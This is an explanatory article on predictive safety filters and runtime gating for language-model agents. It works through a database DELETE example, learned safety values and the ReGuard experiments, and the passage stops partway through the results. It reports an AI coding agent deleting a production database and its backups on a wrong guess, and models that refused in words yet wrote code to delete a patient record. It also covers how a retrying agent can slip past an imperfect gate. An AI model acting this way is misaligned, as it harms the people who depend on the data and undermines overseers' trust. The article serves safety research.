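# Simulating actions before executing them: predictive safety filters for language-model agents

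## How a predictive safety filter works, and what a language-model agent does

A predictive safety filter checks an automatic controller's actions at runtime by predicting where each one would lead before it takes effect. If the system could still return to safety afterwards, the filter lets the action through unchanged; otherwise, a backup controller takes over. Control engineers developed the method for aircraft, cars and robots whose main controller they cannot fully verify in advance, for instance because it is a neural network or a human pilot. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that the check does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can change that controller without repeating the safety verification.

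A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model, an AI system that produces text, act on outside software through tool calls, which are structured commands such as a database query or an email. Some tool calls delete records, send money or change who may open a file. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) proposed putting a safety filter around such agents. They object that most existing guardrails classify a model's output and refuse when it looks dangerous, even though refusing can also do harm. In their example, an agent driving a fast car causes a crash if it merely declines to steer around an obstacle. Whether a filter can do better than refusal for tool calls depends on whether a call's consequences can be forecast, whether the forecasts improve what the agent does, and whether there is a safe action to fall back on.

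### The parts of the filter

The *state* of a system, written $x$, is everything about it that affects what happens next. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. The *action* $u$ is whatever the controller does in one time step, such as accelerating or braking. A *dynamics model* $f$ gives the next state from the current state and the action, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$. If the outcome is partly random, the model gives a probability distribution over next states instead. The *failure set* $F$ contains the states that the system must never enter, such as those in which the car touches an obstacle.

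A system can be outside the failure set now and still be unable to avoid entering it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet crashed but cannot brake in time. The filter therefore has to keep the system within a smaller set of states. One way to define that set starts from a *backup policy* $\pi_b$, also called the fallback, which is the rule for acting that takes over when the filter rejects a proposed action. For a car, the backup policy may simply be full braking.

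The backup policy must also bring the system to a safe region $S$, which lies outside the failure set and which the system never leaves while the backup policy is in control. For road vehicles, this region is usually a standstill. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of the field, calls this a "minimal risk condition" and gives a stop on the road shoulder as the example. Engineers may use a holding circle for a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air, and a set of safe orbits for a spacecraft.

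The *recoverable set* contains the states from which the backup policy reaches the safe region without passing through the failure set. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, define it over a *horizon* $T$, the number of future steps that a forecast or guarantee covers. Let $\varphi_t(x)$ be the state that results from following the backup policy for $t$ steps from $x$. In discrete time the definition is then

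$$R(T) = \{\, x : \varphi_t(x) \notin F \ \text{for } t = 0, 1, \dots, T, \ \text{and } \varphi_T(x) \in S \,\}.$$

A longer horizon enlarges the recoverable set, because the backup policy has more time to reach $S$. It can also make the forecast less accurate, since a long simulated path is more sensitive to noise. Engineers can shorten the horizon by computing a larger safe region beforehand, though this may be infeasible for systems with many variables.

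### The algorithm and why it works

At each step the system is in some state $x_t$ and the main controller proposes an action $u$. The filter then does the following.

1. It simulates the proposed action, which gives a predicted next state $x' = f(x_t, u)$.
2. From $x'$ it simulates the backup policy for $T$ steps.
3. If the simulated path avoids $F$ and ends in $S$, it executes $u$.
4. Otherwise it discards $u$ and executes $\pi_b(x_t)$, the backup policy's action in the current state.

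The cycle repeats at the next step, and the main controller regains control as soon as one of its proposals passes. The simulation includes only one action from the main controller, and the backup policy chooses the rest. The main controller can therefore be of any kind, including a neural network that nobody understands.

The safety argument is an induction over time steps. Suppose that $x_t$ is in $R(T)$. If the filter executes $u$, the next state $x'$ is in $R(T)$, because the filter has already checked this in simulation. If the filter executes the backup action instead, the system moves one step along a path that avoids $F$ and reaches $S$ after $T$ steps. The new state has $T-1$ steps of that path left, and one more step under the backup policy stays inside $S$, so the new state is also in $R(T)$. A system that starts in $R(T)$ therefore never leaves it, and it never fails, because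 no state in $R(T)$ belongs to $F$.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) proves a theorem of this form and tests the method on a simulated cart that must move to the right while balancing a pole. Bastani trained the main controller on runs of 200 steps, then ran it for 1,000. Without the filter, the controller still moved the cart well but had almost no chance of being in a safe state. The filter kept every state safe. A filter whose backup policy could hold the pole steady but not stop a moving cart was equally safe, but the cart hardly went anywhere. So the quality of the backup policy determines how much useful work the filter allows, even when it doesn't affect safety.

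The induction depends heavily on the setting having known dynamics. It needs a correct dynamics model for both the proposed action and the whole simulated recovery. It also needs the true current state, so Bastani assumes accurate perception. The system must start in the recoverable set, the backup policy must be available whenever the filter needs it, and the safe region must remain safe indefinitely. The failure set must include every unacceptable outcome, because the proof covers only the outcomes in that set. Finally, every action must pass through the filter, and the check must finish in time. If time runs out, Bastani's filter treats the proposed action as unrecoverable and uses the backup policy, which it already verified as safe from the current state in the previous step.

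### A car and an obstacle

For example, a car that travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs four seconds and $v^2/(2a) = 400/10 = 40$ metres to stop. The failure set is contact with an obstacle, the backup policy is full braking, and the safe region is a standstill short of the obstacle. The filter decides once per second, with a horizon of four seconds or more. At 20 m/s the car is recoverable if the obstacle is more than 40 metres away.

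With the obstacle 70 metres ahead, the main controller proposes to hold the car's speed. One more second at 20 m/s would leave 50 metres, more than the 40 it needs to stop, so the filter admits the action. If the obstacle is 55 metres ahead, another second at that speed would leave 35 metres, too little to stop in. The filter therefore brakes at once, and the car stops with 15 metres to spare. Current driving systems use the same quantity. The filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) monitors the "stopping margin", the room that would remain if the car began braking now, and mixes in braking when the margin falls below a threshold.

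The example also shows how a wrong model can cause a crash. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 3 m/s², so the true stopping distance is about 67 metres. The car could still stop if it braked 70 metres from the obstacle, but the filter assumes 5 m/s² and lets it continue to 50 metres. It brakes there and hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. The filter ran as designed, but the action it allowed made the crash unavoidable. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that the guarantees rest on the model assumptions and that minor deviations can make the filter fail. According to *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019), no filter can in general guarantee safety when the dynamics are random.

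Engineers respond by weakening the guarantee and adding margins. In their earlier paper, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, assume a limit on the model's error that holds with a chosen probability, and promise safety only with that probability. The filter plans with its best estimate of the dynamics but tightens the constraints at each further step of the plan. At step $i$ the bounds shrink by a fraction

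$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon \, \frac{1 - \sqrt{\rho^i}}{1 - \sqrt{\rho}},$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the size of the margin and $\rho$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how quickly feedback control can correct a deviation from the plan (smaller is quicker). They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing upright without overshooting. With their values of $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.99$, the bounds at the end of a 20-step plan are about 38 percent tighter than at its start. The pendulum reached the upright position after eight attempts without breaking a constraint, whereas the same learning method without the filter did break them. The method also keeps plans away from regions where the model is too uncertain, so it needs a model that comes with a usable estimate of its own error.

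Margins have a drawback, and so does the basic design. The filter tests whether the backup would succeed after one more step, but the proposed course may be safe even when that test fails. Kim and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated robot in a corridor, where a faster obstacle repeatedly sweeps past and the only refuge is a pocket in the side wall. Under Bastani's method, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal. Its own controller was in charge 55.3 percent of the time. A variant called gatekeeper, which also considers switching to the backup later, left the controller in charge 87.5 percent of the time, and the robot reached its goal.

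Users may switch off a safety filter that intervenes needlessly. Since 2014 the American F-16 fighter has carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which simulates a single recovery manoeuvre (roll to wings level, then pull up) and performs it when the predicted path comes too close to the terrain. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Yet Hobbs and colleagues report that the system's requirements rank preventing collisions last, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". One pilot told the developers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. A filter therefore needs a high *risk recall*, the share of harmful actions that it flags, and a low *false alarm rate*, the share of harmless actions that it flags.

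### Where the design comes from

The idea of pairing a high-performance controller with a dependable one goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. They built it so that factories and the military could upgrade control software without stopping the plant. New code ran alongside an optional, trusted "safety unit". At demonstrations, audience members could insert any bug they liked into the program that balanced an inverted pendulum, and the control got no worse. Crenshaw (2008) summarises Sha's later account of the design as switching between a high-assurance and a high-performance subsystem. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that engineers usually certify beforehand that the baseline controller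 keeps the plant within a prescribed region. That region is hard to compute for complicated systems, and predictive filters replace much of the computation with simulation at run time. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive safety filter, an optimiser looks for the action closest to the proposed one from which some plan still reaches a safe set. If it finds none, the system follows the rest of the last plan that worked. Bastani's model predictive shielding drops the optimiser and simulates one given backup policy, part of which may be a neural network. The four steps above follow this version.

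### The agent loop and a DELETE command

A language-model agent runs in a loop, which Strands Agents' documentation page *Agent Loop* describes. A program calls the model with the instruction and any available context. If the model's output contains a tool call, the program runs the tool and calls the model again with the result. This continues until the model gives a final answer. The model only reads and writes text, and the program makes any changes to a database or mailbox when it executes a tool call.

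Consider an agent at a company that sells goods online. An employee asks it to clear out old customer records. The model proposes a call that lists the tables in the database, and the program returns their names. It then requests the columns of the `customers` table and finds one called `last_login`. Next it proposes this:

`DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_login < '2024-01-01'`

The target is the production database, the live one that the shop and the billing department depend on. The command is valid, and on one reading it does what the employee asked, but its text doesn't show how many rows match. Customers who order by telephone may never log in after opening an account, so the accounts of loyal buyers can look abandoned. A rule elsewhere in the database may also delete a customer's invoices when the customer's record is deleted.

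A safety filter would act between the proposal and its execution, through a component called the *gate*, which decides whether to execute a proposed tool call, block it or send it back for revision. Whether a developer can install a gate depends on who runs the tool. The Open Responses specification, a common format for agent loops, separates tools that the developer hosts from tools that the model provider hosts. When the developer hosts the tool, control returns to the developer's side for each call, and a gate can inspect the DELETE before it runs. When the provider hosts it, the provider keeps control until the model signals that it is finished, so any gate would have to be the provider's own. In Simplex, where a module has a safety unit, Sha and colleagues route all of the module's outside communication through that unit, because otherwise the unit could not hold faulty code in a safe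 state. An agent that can reach the database another way, for instance by writing and running a script, would similarly escape the gate.

An agent with a gate still needs counterparts to the filter's other parts. Pandya and colleagues define these for agents in general. The state is the true condition of the world, which the agent observes only through a text description, such as the HTML of a web page. The action is the sequence of text the model produces. They define failure by outcomes rather than wording, so a shopping assistant's failure set might contain every bank balance below the user's monthly cost of living.

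For the DELETE, the state would have to include the customer rows, the invoices that refer to them, any copies held elsewhere and the other programs that read this data. The dynamics model would have to predict the condition of all of these after the command runs and after each step of a recovery. The car's dynamics model was a line of arithmetic, but one candidate here is a *world model*, a learned predictor of what an environment will do after an action, which is often itself a language model.

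Someone who understands the business has to decide what belongs in the failure set. Losing invoices that the company must keep for the tax office surely belongs in it, but losing an account that nobody has used for years may be the purpose of the task.

The filter also needs a backup policy that works from the state after the proposed action. Before allowing the DELETE, it would have to establish that some further action, such as restoring the table from last night's copy, could still bring the database back to a condition the company can live with. Blocking the command leaves the table as it was, which is much like bringing the car to a standstill, provided the agent has not already carried out half of a larger job. This leaves three questions: what could predict the state of the database after the DELETE, who would decide which of the possible states count as failures, and what would do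 for the database what the brakes do for the car.

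## The case that the pattern does not transfer

The proof behind a predictive safety filter assumes that the designer has supplied a state, a dynamics model, a failure set, a safe region and a backup policy. Sceptics doubt that anyone can supply these for tool calls. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to shielding, a closely related method that blocks or corrects actions according to a formal specification. They write that shielding requires known safety dynamics and that the environments of language-model agents "structurally violate" this requirement. They make the point in one sentence, but a full case has to examine each of the five ingredients. For the DELETE on the shop's database, each is missing or incomplete.

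People who build such filters accept part of this argument. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) derive a filter from an agent's logs because existing predictive safety filters start from a dynamics model, and agents don't come with one.

### Hidden state and undocumented dynamics

A car's sensors measure its position, its speed and the distance to an obstacle many times a second. The shop's customer records, by contrast, are spread across its production database, the payment provider, the newsletter service and perhaps a spreadsheet that somebody in accounts exported. The gate can query the database but perhaps none of the others. Some facts it needs, such as whether the employee has confirmed the deletion, are somewhere in the agent's transcript, which Baheri and Wei call "an unbounded object"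 because it grows with every prompt, call and reply. In conventional safety-critical software, a state machine records which stage the program has reached. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, point out that an agent has no such record, and that its course depends on what the model infers from the text so far.

A tool's reply may also leave out most of what the call did. In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test environment on ServiceNow, a platform companies use for IT support and other internal work. The environment has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, which the agent cannot see. In their example, an agent assigns another piece of equipment to an employee, and the call returns a success message. Because the employee now has more than three items, one workflow lowers their clearance.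 This triggers another workflow, which removes any item the employee is no longer cleared to have. Neither effect appears in the reply. One sample log lists 88 changes in four tables after a single update.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, proved what hidden state costs. Suppose the gate cannot find out whether a rule elsewhere in the shop's database deletes invoices along with customers. If there is such a rule, the DELETE is a disaster, and if there isn't, it is harmless. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the gate allows the command where it is harmful, $\beta$ the probability that it withholds the command where it is harmless, and $\delta$ a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the gate's information separates the two cases. Then

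$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

When $\delta = 0$, the gate receives the same information whether the DELETE is harmful or harmless, so it must allow the command equally often in both cases. If it allows the harmful DELETE at most 5 percent of the time, it blocks the harmless one at least 95 percent of the time. No algorithm can improve this tradeoff without more information, such as the result of a query that lists the database's deletion rules.

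The dynamics are no easier to obtain. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (Nair, Bechard and colleagues, 2026) represents the next state of a business platform as a draw from $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, c)$. Here $s_t$ is the current state, $a_t$ is the action, and $c$ is the configuration, meaning all the rules, workflows, approval policies and access lists that one company has installed. The same action can have different effects in two companies, or in one company a month apart, because configurations differ between companies and administrators keep changing them. Models trained on past transitions lost most of their advantage on configurations absent from their training data.

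The configuration also leaves out people. A customer who gets an unexpected email may complain, and a colleague who notices a missing record may re-enter it. Baheri and Wei have to assume that the environment responds to a call the same way whichever controller issued it. They argue that this holds for a file system, but they exclude environments that adapt to the agent's identity, as people often do.

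A wrong prediction of an action's effects may already have led one company to lose its database. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reports that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted a storage volume belonging to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took one call to the cloud provider and nine seconds. When the founder later asked why, the model replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, which developers use for testing. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause, but a filter relying on that forecast would have allowed the call.

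### Harm without a distance

The car's filter can measure in metres how close the car is to failure. No comparable measure exists for the DELETE command. Changing one character, from `<` to `>`, would delete the records of customers who have logged in recently and keep the rest, while rewording the whole command might not change its effect. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own proposal. They would like guarantees that weaken gradually as an agent's behaviour departs from what its designers assumed, but this requires a way to measure the distance between meanings, which nobody has.

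Safety margins require a measure of distance, even though the basic filter does not. Wabersich and Zeilinger create margins by tightening numerical bounds, and a rule such as "do not delete active customers" has no numerical bound to tighten. A database filter would therefore have to run without margins, even though its model is much worse than the car's.

Deciding whether an outcome belongs in the failure set is harder still. The same deletion, leaving the same rows, can be a success or a disaster depending on whether the shop's owner wanted it or the agent misread a request. Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) uses an assistant that sends email and payments under three rules to show where the difficulty begins. A gate can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient exactly, by keeping a running total, and can also enforce a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access.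 The third rule forbids emailing personal information to unapproved recipients, and a judge that sometimes errs has to decide whether a text contains personal information. Ray notes that shields assume a condition that a program can check without error. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that change cloud infrastructure, where protection against mistakes of meaning remains probabilistic.

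If an agent can retry after a rejection, an imperfect gate is more likely to let an unsafe action through. Wan and colleagues consider a gate that wrongly admits 5 percent of unsafe proposals. If the agent submits ten different unsafe proposals and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 percent. With fifty proposals it is 92 percent. The increase is smaller when the errors are correlated, and disappears when the gate either admits all the proposals or rejects them all. But a developer cannot treat the error rate per proposal as the error rate of the whole system.

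### No standstill and no verified way back

A stopped car stays where it is, but the systems an agent works on keep changing after the agent stops. If the gate blocks the DELETE, the nightly billing job still runs and other employees still edit records. The agent may also have done part of the work. If it has already removed the old customers from the newsletter service and cancelled their stored payment details, stopping leaves them listed as customers in one system but not in another. On ServiceNow, a single update can start the countdown on a promised response time, which continues even if the agent does nothing further. After the PocketOS deletion, some rental firms could not find the records of customers arriving to collect their cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

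Formal treatments of agents tend to assume that stopping is safe. Baheri and Wei give the agent an action called HALT, which hands control to a human, and assume that using it in any state that is not already unsafe leads to a permanently safe state. In Ray's model, blocking is a safe default because the model includes only external effects. It leaves out delays, retries and changes to the agent's memory, and Ray says these need a different model when they affect what the agent proposes next.

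The Simplex architecture depends most on its backup policy. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller need not do everything the advanced one does, but it must be a simple and verified way to maintain or recover safety. For the shop, the obvious backup policy is to restore last night's copy, but that would lose every order placed since the copy was made, and it could not recall an email. The restore could also fail outright. PocketOS kept its recent backups on the same volume as the live data, so the call that destroyed the database also destroyed them, and the newest surviving copy was three months old. The filter therefore has to consider whether a proposed action would disable the backup policy itself, which a filter for a car doesn't usually have to do.

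How to adapt Simplex and similar ideas to language-driven controllers "remains an open question", according to Yu and colleagues. They gave seven models four tasks, one of which was to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Some models refused in words, then read the patient file several times and wrote code to remove the record. In a legitimate task, some computed the right average but kept recomputing it until they ran out of turns. Yu and colleagues think Simplex is hard to apply because such failures come from probabilistic reasoning rather than faulty hardware or explicit logic errors. This reason is weak, because Simplex was built to work whatever is wrong with the main controller. A better reason is the lack of a verified fallback. The supervision layer that Yu and colleagues propose compares what the agent declares with what it does and terminates the run when the two conflict,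 so it also works only if stopping is safe.

### The argument for three layers

Bensalem and colleagues also argue that no single layer of checks, however well designed, can make an agent safe. In their example, a caregiver asks a care robot to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if needed. Whether the plan respects the request, the rules and the caregiver's authority depends on $I_U$, the information available before the robot observes anything. Whether the robot is operating in conditions it is certified for depends on a larger set, $I_O$, which adds sensor data, such as the fact that one room is closed for a procedure. Whether it avoids collisions depends on $I_F$, which adds the path it actually follows.

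The sets are nested, $I_U \subset I_O \subset I_F$. $I_U$ is not enough to determine whether conditions are acceptable, because two runs with the same request can meet different conditions. Even if the conditions are also the same, the runs can follow different paths, so determining whether the robot will hit someone takes more than $I_O$. Bensalem and colleagues also require a checker to confirm authorisation before it observes the world, judge conditions from real observations, and judge motion from the real path instead of a simulation. They conclude that a design with fewer than three independently certified stages either breaks one of these requirements or contains all three stages inside a single component.

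The facts about information are right, but they do not rule out a single filter. The sets are nested, so a checker with the latest information also has the earlier information. The argument excludes a checker that runs only once, at the start, but a predictive safety filter runs before every action and can use the request, the policy and the latest readings each time. Bensalem and colleagues would reply that such a filter is three layers combined, and they concede in their appendix that a single layer is logically possible. But if every adequate filter counts as three layers, the theorem is no objection to building one. There is still a sensible case for keeping the checks separate, since auditors can then estimate how often each one fails and combine the estimates into a bound for the whole system.

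The requirements are also open to challenge. A ban on certifying motion by simulation would rule out Bastani's filter and the F-16's collision avoidance system, which depend on their models just as an agent's filter would. Bensalem and colleagues themselves use precomputed simulations in their third layer, along with control barrier functions, which use a dynamics model to correct commands.

The gate should read the table before deciding whether the DELETE is authorised, because whether the employee meant this command depends on whose accounts match it. Reading does no harm as long as the gate finishes before the command runs. The third layer also seems to be there because a controller can correct the robot's movements many times a second, whereas a gate has no such control over a DELETE that the database is already executing. The argument does establish that a gate needs the request and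 the policy as well as the state, and that a dynamics model supplies neither the request nor the policy.

Some agent environments also meet the requirement for known dynamics. *MENTOR* (2026) shields tool-using agents by modelling a procedure as a game and tracking the agent's calls through it. A language model translates the task description and the tools' outputs into events in the game, and a deterministic program determines which calls are unsafe. The designer needs to know only how the procedure unfolds, not how the whole environment behaves. The translation is the weak point, because if the language model mislabels an output, the shield will have the wrong position for the agent in the game.

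### What software allows that a car does not

The best reply to the sceptic is that engineers can test an action on a copy of a database, which they cannot do with a moving car. They can run the DELETE on the copy and count the missing rows. *SiLR* (2026) screens tool calls in a similar way, using a single step of simulation. Engineers can also usually hold the DELETE until the employee returns, whereas a car at 20 m/s travels 20 metres if its filter takes a second to run.

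An agent can read much of the missing dynamics model because business rules and workflows are records in the system, whereas a car cannot look up the friction of the road ahead. Nair and colleagues built agents that look up the relevant records before predicting what a call will do. These agents recovered much of the accuracy that the same models had when given the rules directly. The method fails where access controls hide the rules, and it is weaker where the result depends on the order in which the platform runs them, because the configuration does not show that order.

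Logs reveal some of the hidden state. Gupta and colleagues gave agents a record of every database change after each call, as well as the tool's reply. The share of tasks completed without breaking a constraint rose from 4 to 30 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 2 to 14 percent for GPT-5.1. Both models date from 2025, so their low scores are weak evidence about current models, but the size of the improvement suggests that missing information caused much of the trouble. The logs roughly doubled the cost per task for Sonnet, and many companies restrict access to them. They also arrive after the call, so they can inform the agent's next decision but cannot prevent damage from the call itself.

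Finally, engineers can limit what the agent can do, which reduces the need for a predictive filter more than it helps anyone build one. The shop could give the agent a database account that cannot delete customers, or one that can delete at most ten a day. Ray's cap on transfers is a limit of this kind and involves no forecast. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses small Python checks on a tool's arguments and the state of the database, and finds that they can raise task success because they stop agents from silently corrupting data that the task depends on. PocketOS had few such limits. The agent's credentials gave it broad permissions, and the provider's interface did not require confirmation.

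These advantages supply much of the state and the dynamics, but only for systems the company controls. The shop can copy its own database, but it cannot copy the payment provider's or the customers who will read an email. It can come closer to a standstill by locking a table and suspending scheduled jobs, though customers will keep placing orders. It can also keep a backup that the agent's credentials cannot access, which lets it recover data but not reverse what people have done in the meantime.

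Testing on a copy helps least with defining the failure set. Counting rules such as Ray's cap cover part of the set, and a company can add more. A test on a copy could list every account the DELETE would remove, but someone would still have to know which of those customers the shop wanted to keep.

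## Learning from outcomes which situations can still be saved

Pandya and colleagues accept that nobody can write down the dynamics of an agent's environment, and they think a safety filter can work without them. They train a language model in a simulator, where it tries many actions and receives the measured outcomes. The model learns to estimate, from the same text the agent reads, how close to failure the agent will come even if it does everything right from then on. This estimate replaces the dynamics model, the recoverable set and the backup policy. The engineer still has to supply a simulator and a way to measure failure.

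### The best achievable worst margin

The *margin function* $\ell(s)$ is the signed distance from a state $s$ to the failure set, positive outside the set and negative inside it. For the shopping assistant that must not spend money its user needs for living costs, the margin is the bank balance minus those costs. A user with $1,000 and monthly costs of $600 has a margin of $400.

The margin describes only the present. The *safety value function* $V$ gives the lowest margin the agent will pass through if it does its best to avoid failure:

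$$V(z_0) = \max_{\pi} \min_{t \ge 0} \ell(s_t).$$

The minimum picks out the worst moment, and the maximum picks the policy $\pi$ that makes that moment least bad. The agent cannot observe the state $s$ directly, so the function takes the *latent state* $z$, a numerical encoding of the agent's recent observations and actions. If $V$ is negative, failure is unavoidable. The latent states where $V$ is zero or more form the *maximal latent safe set*. It can be larger than the recoverable set, which contains only the states that one given backup policy can save.

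Nobody could compute $V$ by trying every policy, but a *Bellman equation* relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. For known dynamics $f$, *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives it as

$$V(s) = \min\{\, \ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a)) \,\}.$$

The worst margin from now on is either the present one or the worst one on the best continuation, whichever is lower.

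Suppose an agent has the $1,000 and three steps to buy a laptop. It can buy a new one in instalments, for $100 now and $200 at each of the next two steps, or a refurbished one for $350. At the second step, it can settle the instalment debt early for $350, or add a $30 case to the refurbished laptop.

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Balance after each step | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instalments | Pay $200 | $900, $700, $500 | −$100 |
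| Instalments | Settle for $350 | $900, $550, $550 | −$50 |
| Refurbished | Add a case | $650, $620, $620 | +$20 |
| Refurbished | Buy nothing | $650, $650, $650 | +$50 |

The calculation starts at the end, where the value equals the margin. After step 2, an agent that has paid one instalment has $700 and a margin of $100, but it still owes $200, so the value is $\min\{100, -100\} = -100$. The other three values do not change. After step 1, the value with instalments is $\min\{300, \max(-100, -50)\} = -50$, and the value with the refurbished laptop is $\min\{50, \max(20, 50)\} = 50$. At the start, the value is $\min\{400, \max(-50, 50)\} = 50$.

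The user can therefore stay above $600, but only if the agent buys the refurbished laptop. A check that looked only one step ahead would rank the instalments higher, because they leave $900 instead of $650.

The same calculation provides every part of the filter. Let $Q(z,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ and then acting as safely as possible. The monitor checks whether $Q$ is positive for the agent's proposed action. If so, the filter executes that action. Otherwise, it executes the fallback, which is the action with the highest $Q$. Here the instalments have a $Q$ of −50, so the filter would buy the refurbished laptop instead. The filter doesn't simulate anything at runtime, because after training $Q$ already summarises the forecast in one number. $Q$ also doesn't depend on how the main agent behaves, so one filter can protect several agents.

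When outcomes are uncertain, Pandya and colleagues average the value over the possible next observations. This can hide a serious risk. An action with a 90 percent chance of +100 and a 10 percent chance of −500 averages +40, so the filter would allow it. They mention a stricter version that plans for the worst case but do not use it in their experiments.

### Why training needs a discount

With thousands of possible web pages, no one can list the states and work backwards. Training instead starts with a guess for $V$ and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, but the guess can get stuck at a wrong value. For an idle account with a margin of $50, the equation is $V = \min\{50, V\}$, which holds for the correct answer of 50 but also for 0 and −1,000, so a guess that starts too low never improves.

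The usual remedy, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, describe, is a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. In the notation used here, the equation becomes

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\{\, \ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a)) \,\}.$$

One can read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the episode ends now, in which case only the present margin counts. With discounting, 50 is the only solution for the idle account. Each update removes at least 1 percent of the error when $\gamma = 0.99$.

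The discount also makes distant failures look less serious. Suppose the margin stays at $300 for $n$ steps and then falls to −$50 for good, whatever the agent does. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted value is $300 - 350 \times 0.99^n$, which is positive when the loss is 16 or more steps away. A filter using this value would then treat a hopeless situation as safe. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in a variant where the agent must also reach a goal, the exact discounted solution never marks a hopeless state as safe. Pandya and colleagues use this variant for their driving tests.

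Safety values for long tasks are also slow to learn, because each update passes information about a failure back by only one step. Chen and colleagues instead train on recorded segments of random length, and report more accurate safety values for humanoid robots. Some agents' mistakes may cause harm only after hundreds of tool calls, so learning from them would probably require a similar method.

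### From a language model to a filter

The filter, called ReGuard, is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model. A language model scores every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Pandya and colleagues train ReGuard so that these scores become values of $Q$. For example, if the agent must answer a driving question with A, B or C, the score for C estimates how safe that answer is.

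They use double deep Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, and adjust only a small set of added weights. Training for safety alone could turn the model's output into gibberish, so they restrict each choice from the full 128,256 tokens to the most likely ones, which together hold 90 percent of the original model's probability.

Training on one graphics card took 66 hours for driving and 150 hours for shopping. A small network that received the car's position and heading as numbers took only one hour to train. In both domains an action is a single token, either a letter or the number of a button, whereas a DELETE command is much longer.

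### Driving

In the driving test, a simulated car moves at constant speed along a road with two round obstacles. The agent reads a description of distances and angles, then steers left, right or straight on. The margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge.

Pandya and colleagues first let each guardrail steer the car by itself. As an upper bound, they trained a controller in the same way as ReGuard but on the car's true state. They also had existing language models judge safety and choose the steering without further training. Two more models learned from a reward for each action, based on either a language model's judgement or the upper-bound controller's choices. The F1 score, between 0 and 1, measures how well a monitor's judgements of which situations are still safe match those of the upper bound.

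| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% | 1.00 |
| Rewarded for copying that controller | 81.9% | 16.2% | – |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% | 0.99 |
| Rewarded by a language model's opinion | 44.4% | 55.6% | – |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.4% | 70.2% | 0.29 |
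| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% | 0.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% | 0.78 |

ReGuard comes close to the upper bound even though it works only from text. The language models in the comparison are old, and GPT-5 ran with little reasoning, so their results are weak evidence about what a current model could do without training. The two models trained on single actions are a more useful comparison. One nearly matched the upper bound because its reward already contained the correct long-term answer, and the other, whose reward lacked that answer, did much worse.

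The F1 score of 0.99 compares ReGuard's judgement with what an excellent controller could still save, but in use ReGuard has to rely on its own fallback. It flagged only 56 percent of the proposed actions from which that fallback could not recover (its risk recall), with a false alarm rate of about 1 percent. Pandya and colleagues explain that the learned value overestimates what the fallback can do.

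They then used ReGuard as a filter around three Llama agents with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They compared it mainly with LlamaGuard, a classifier that blocks unsafe outputs, which they retrained on examples labelled by whether the next state was a failure. When the retrained classifier detected danger, it ended the simulation.

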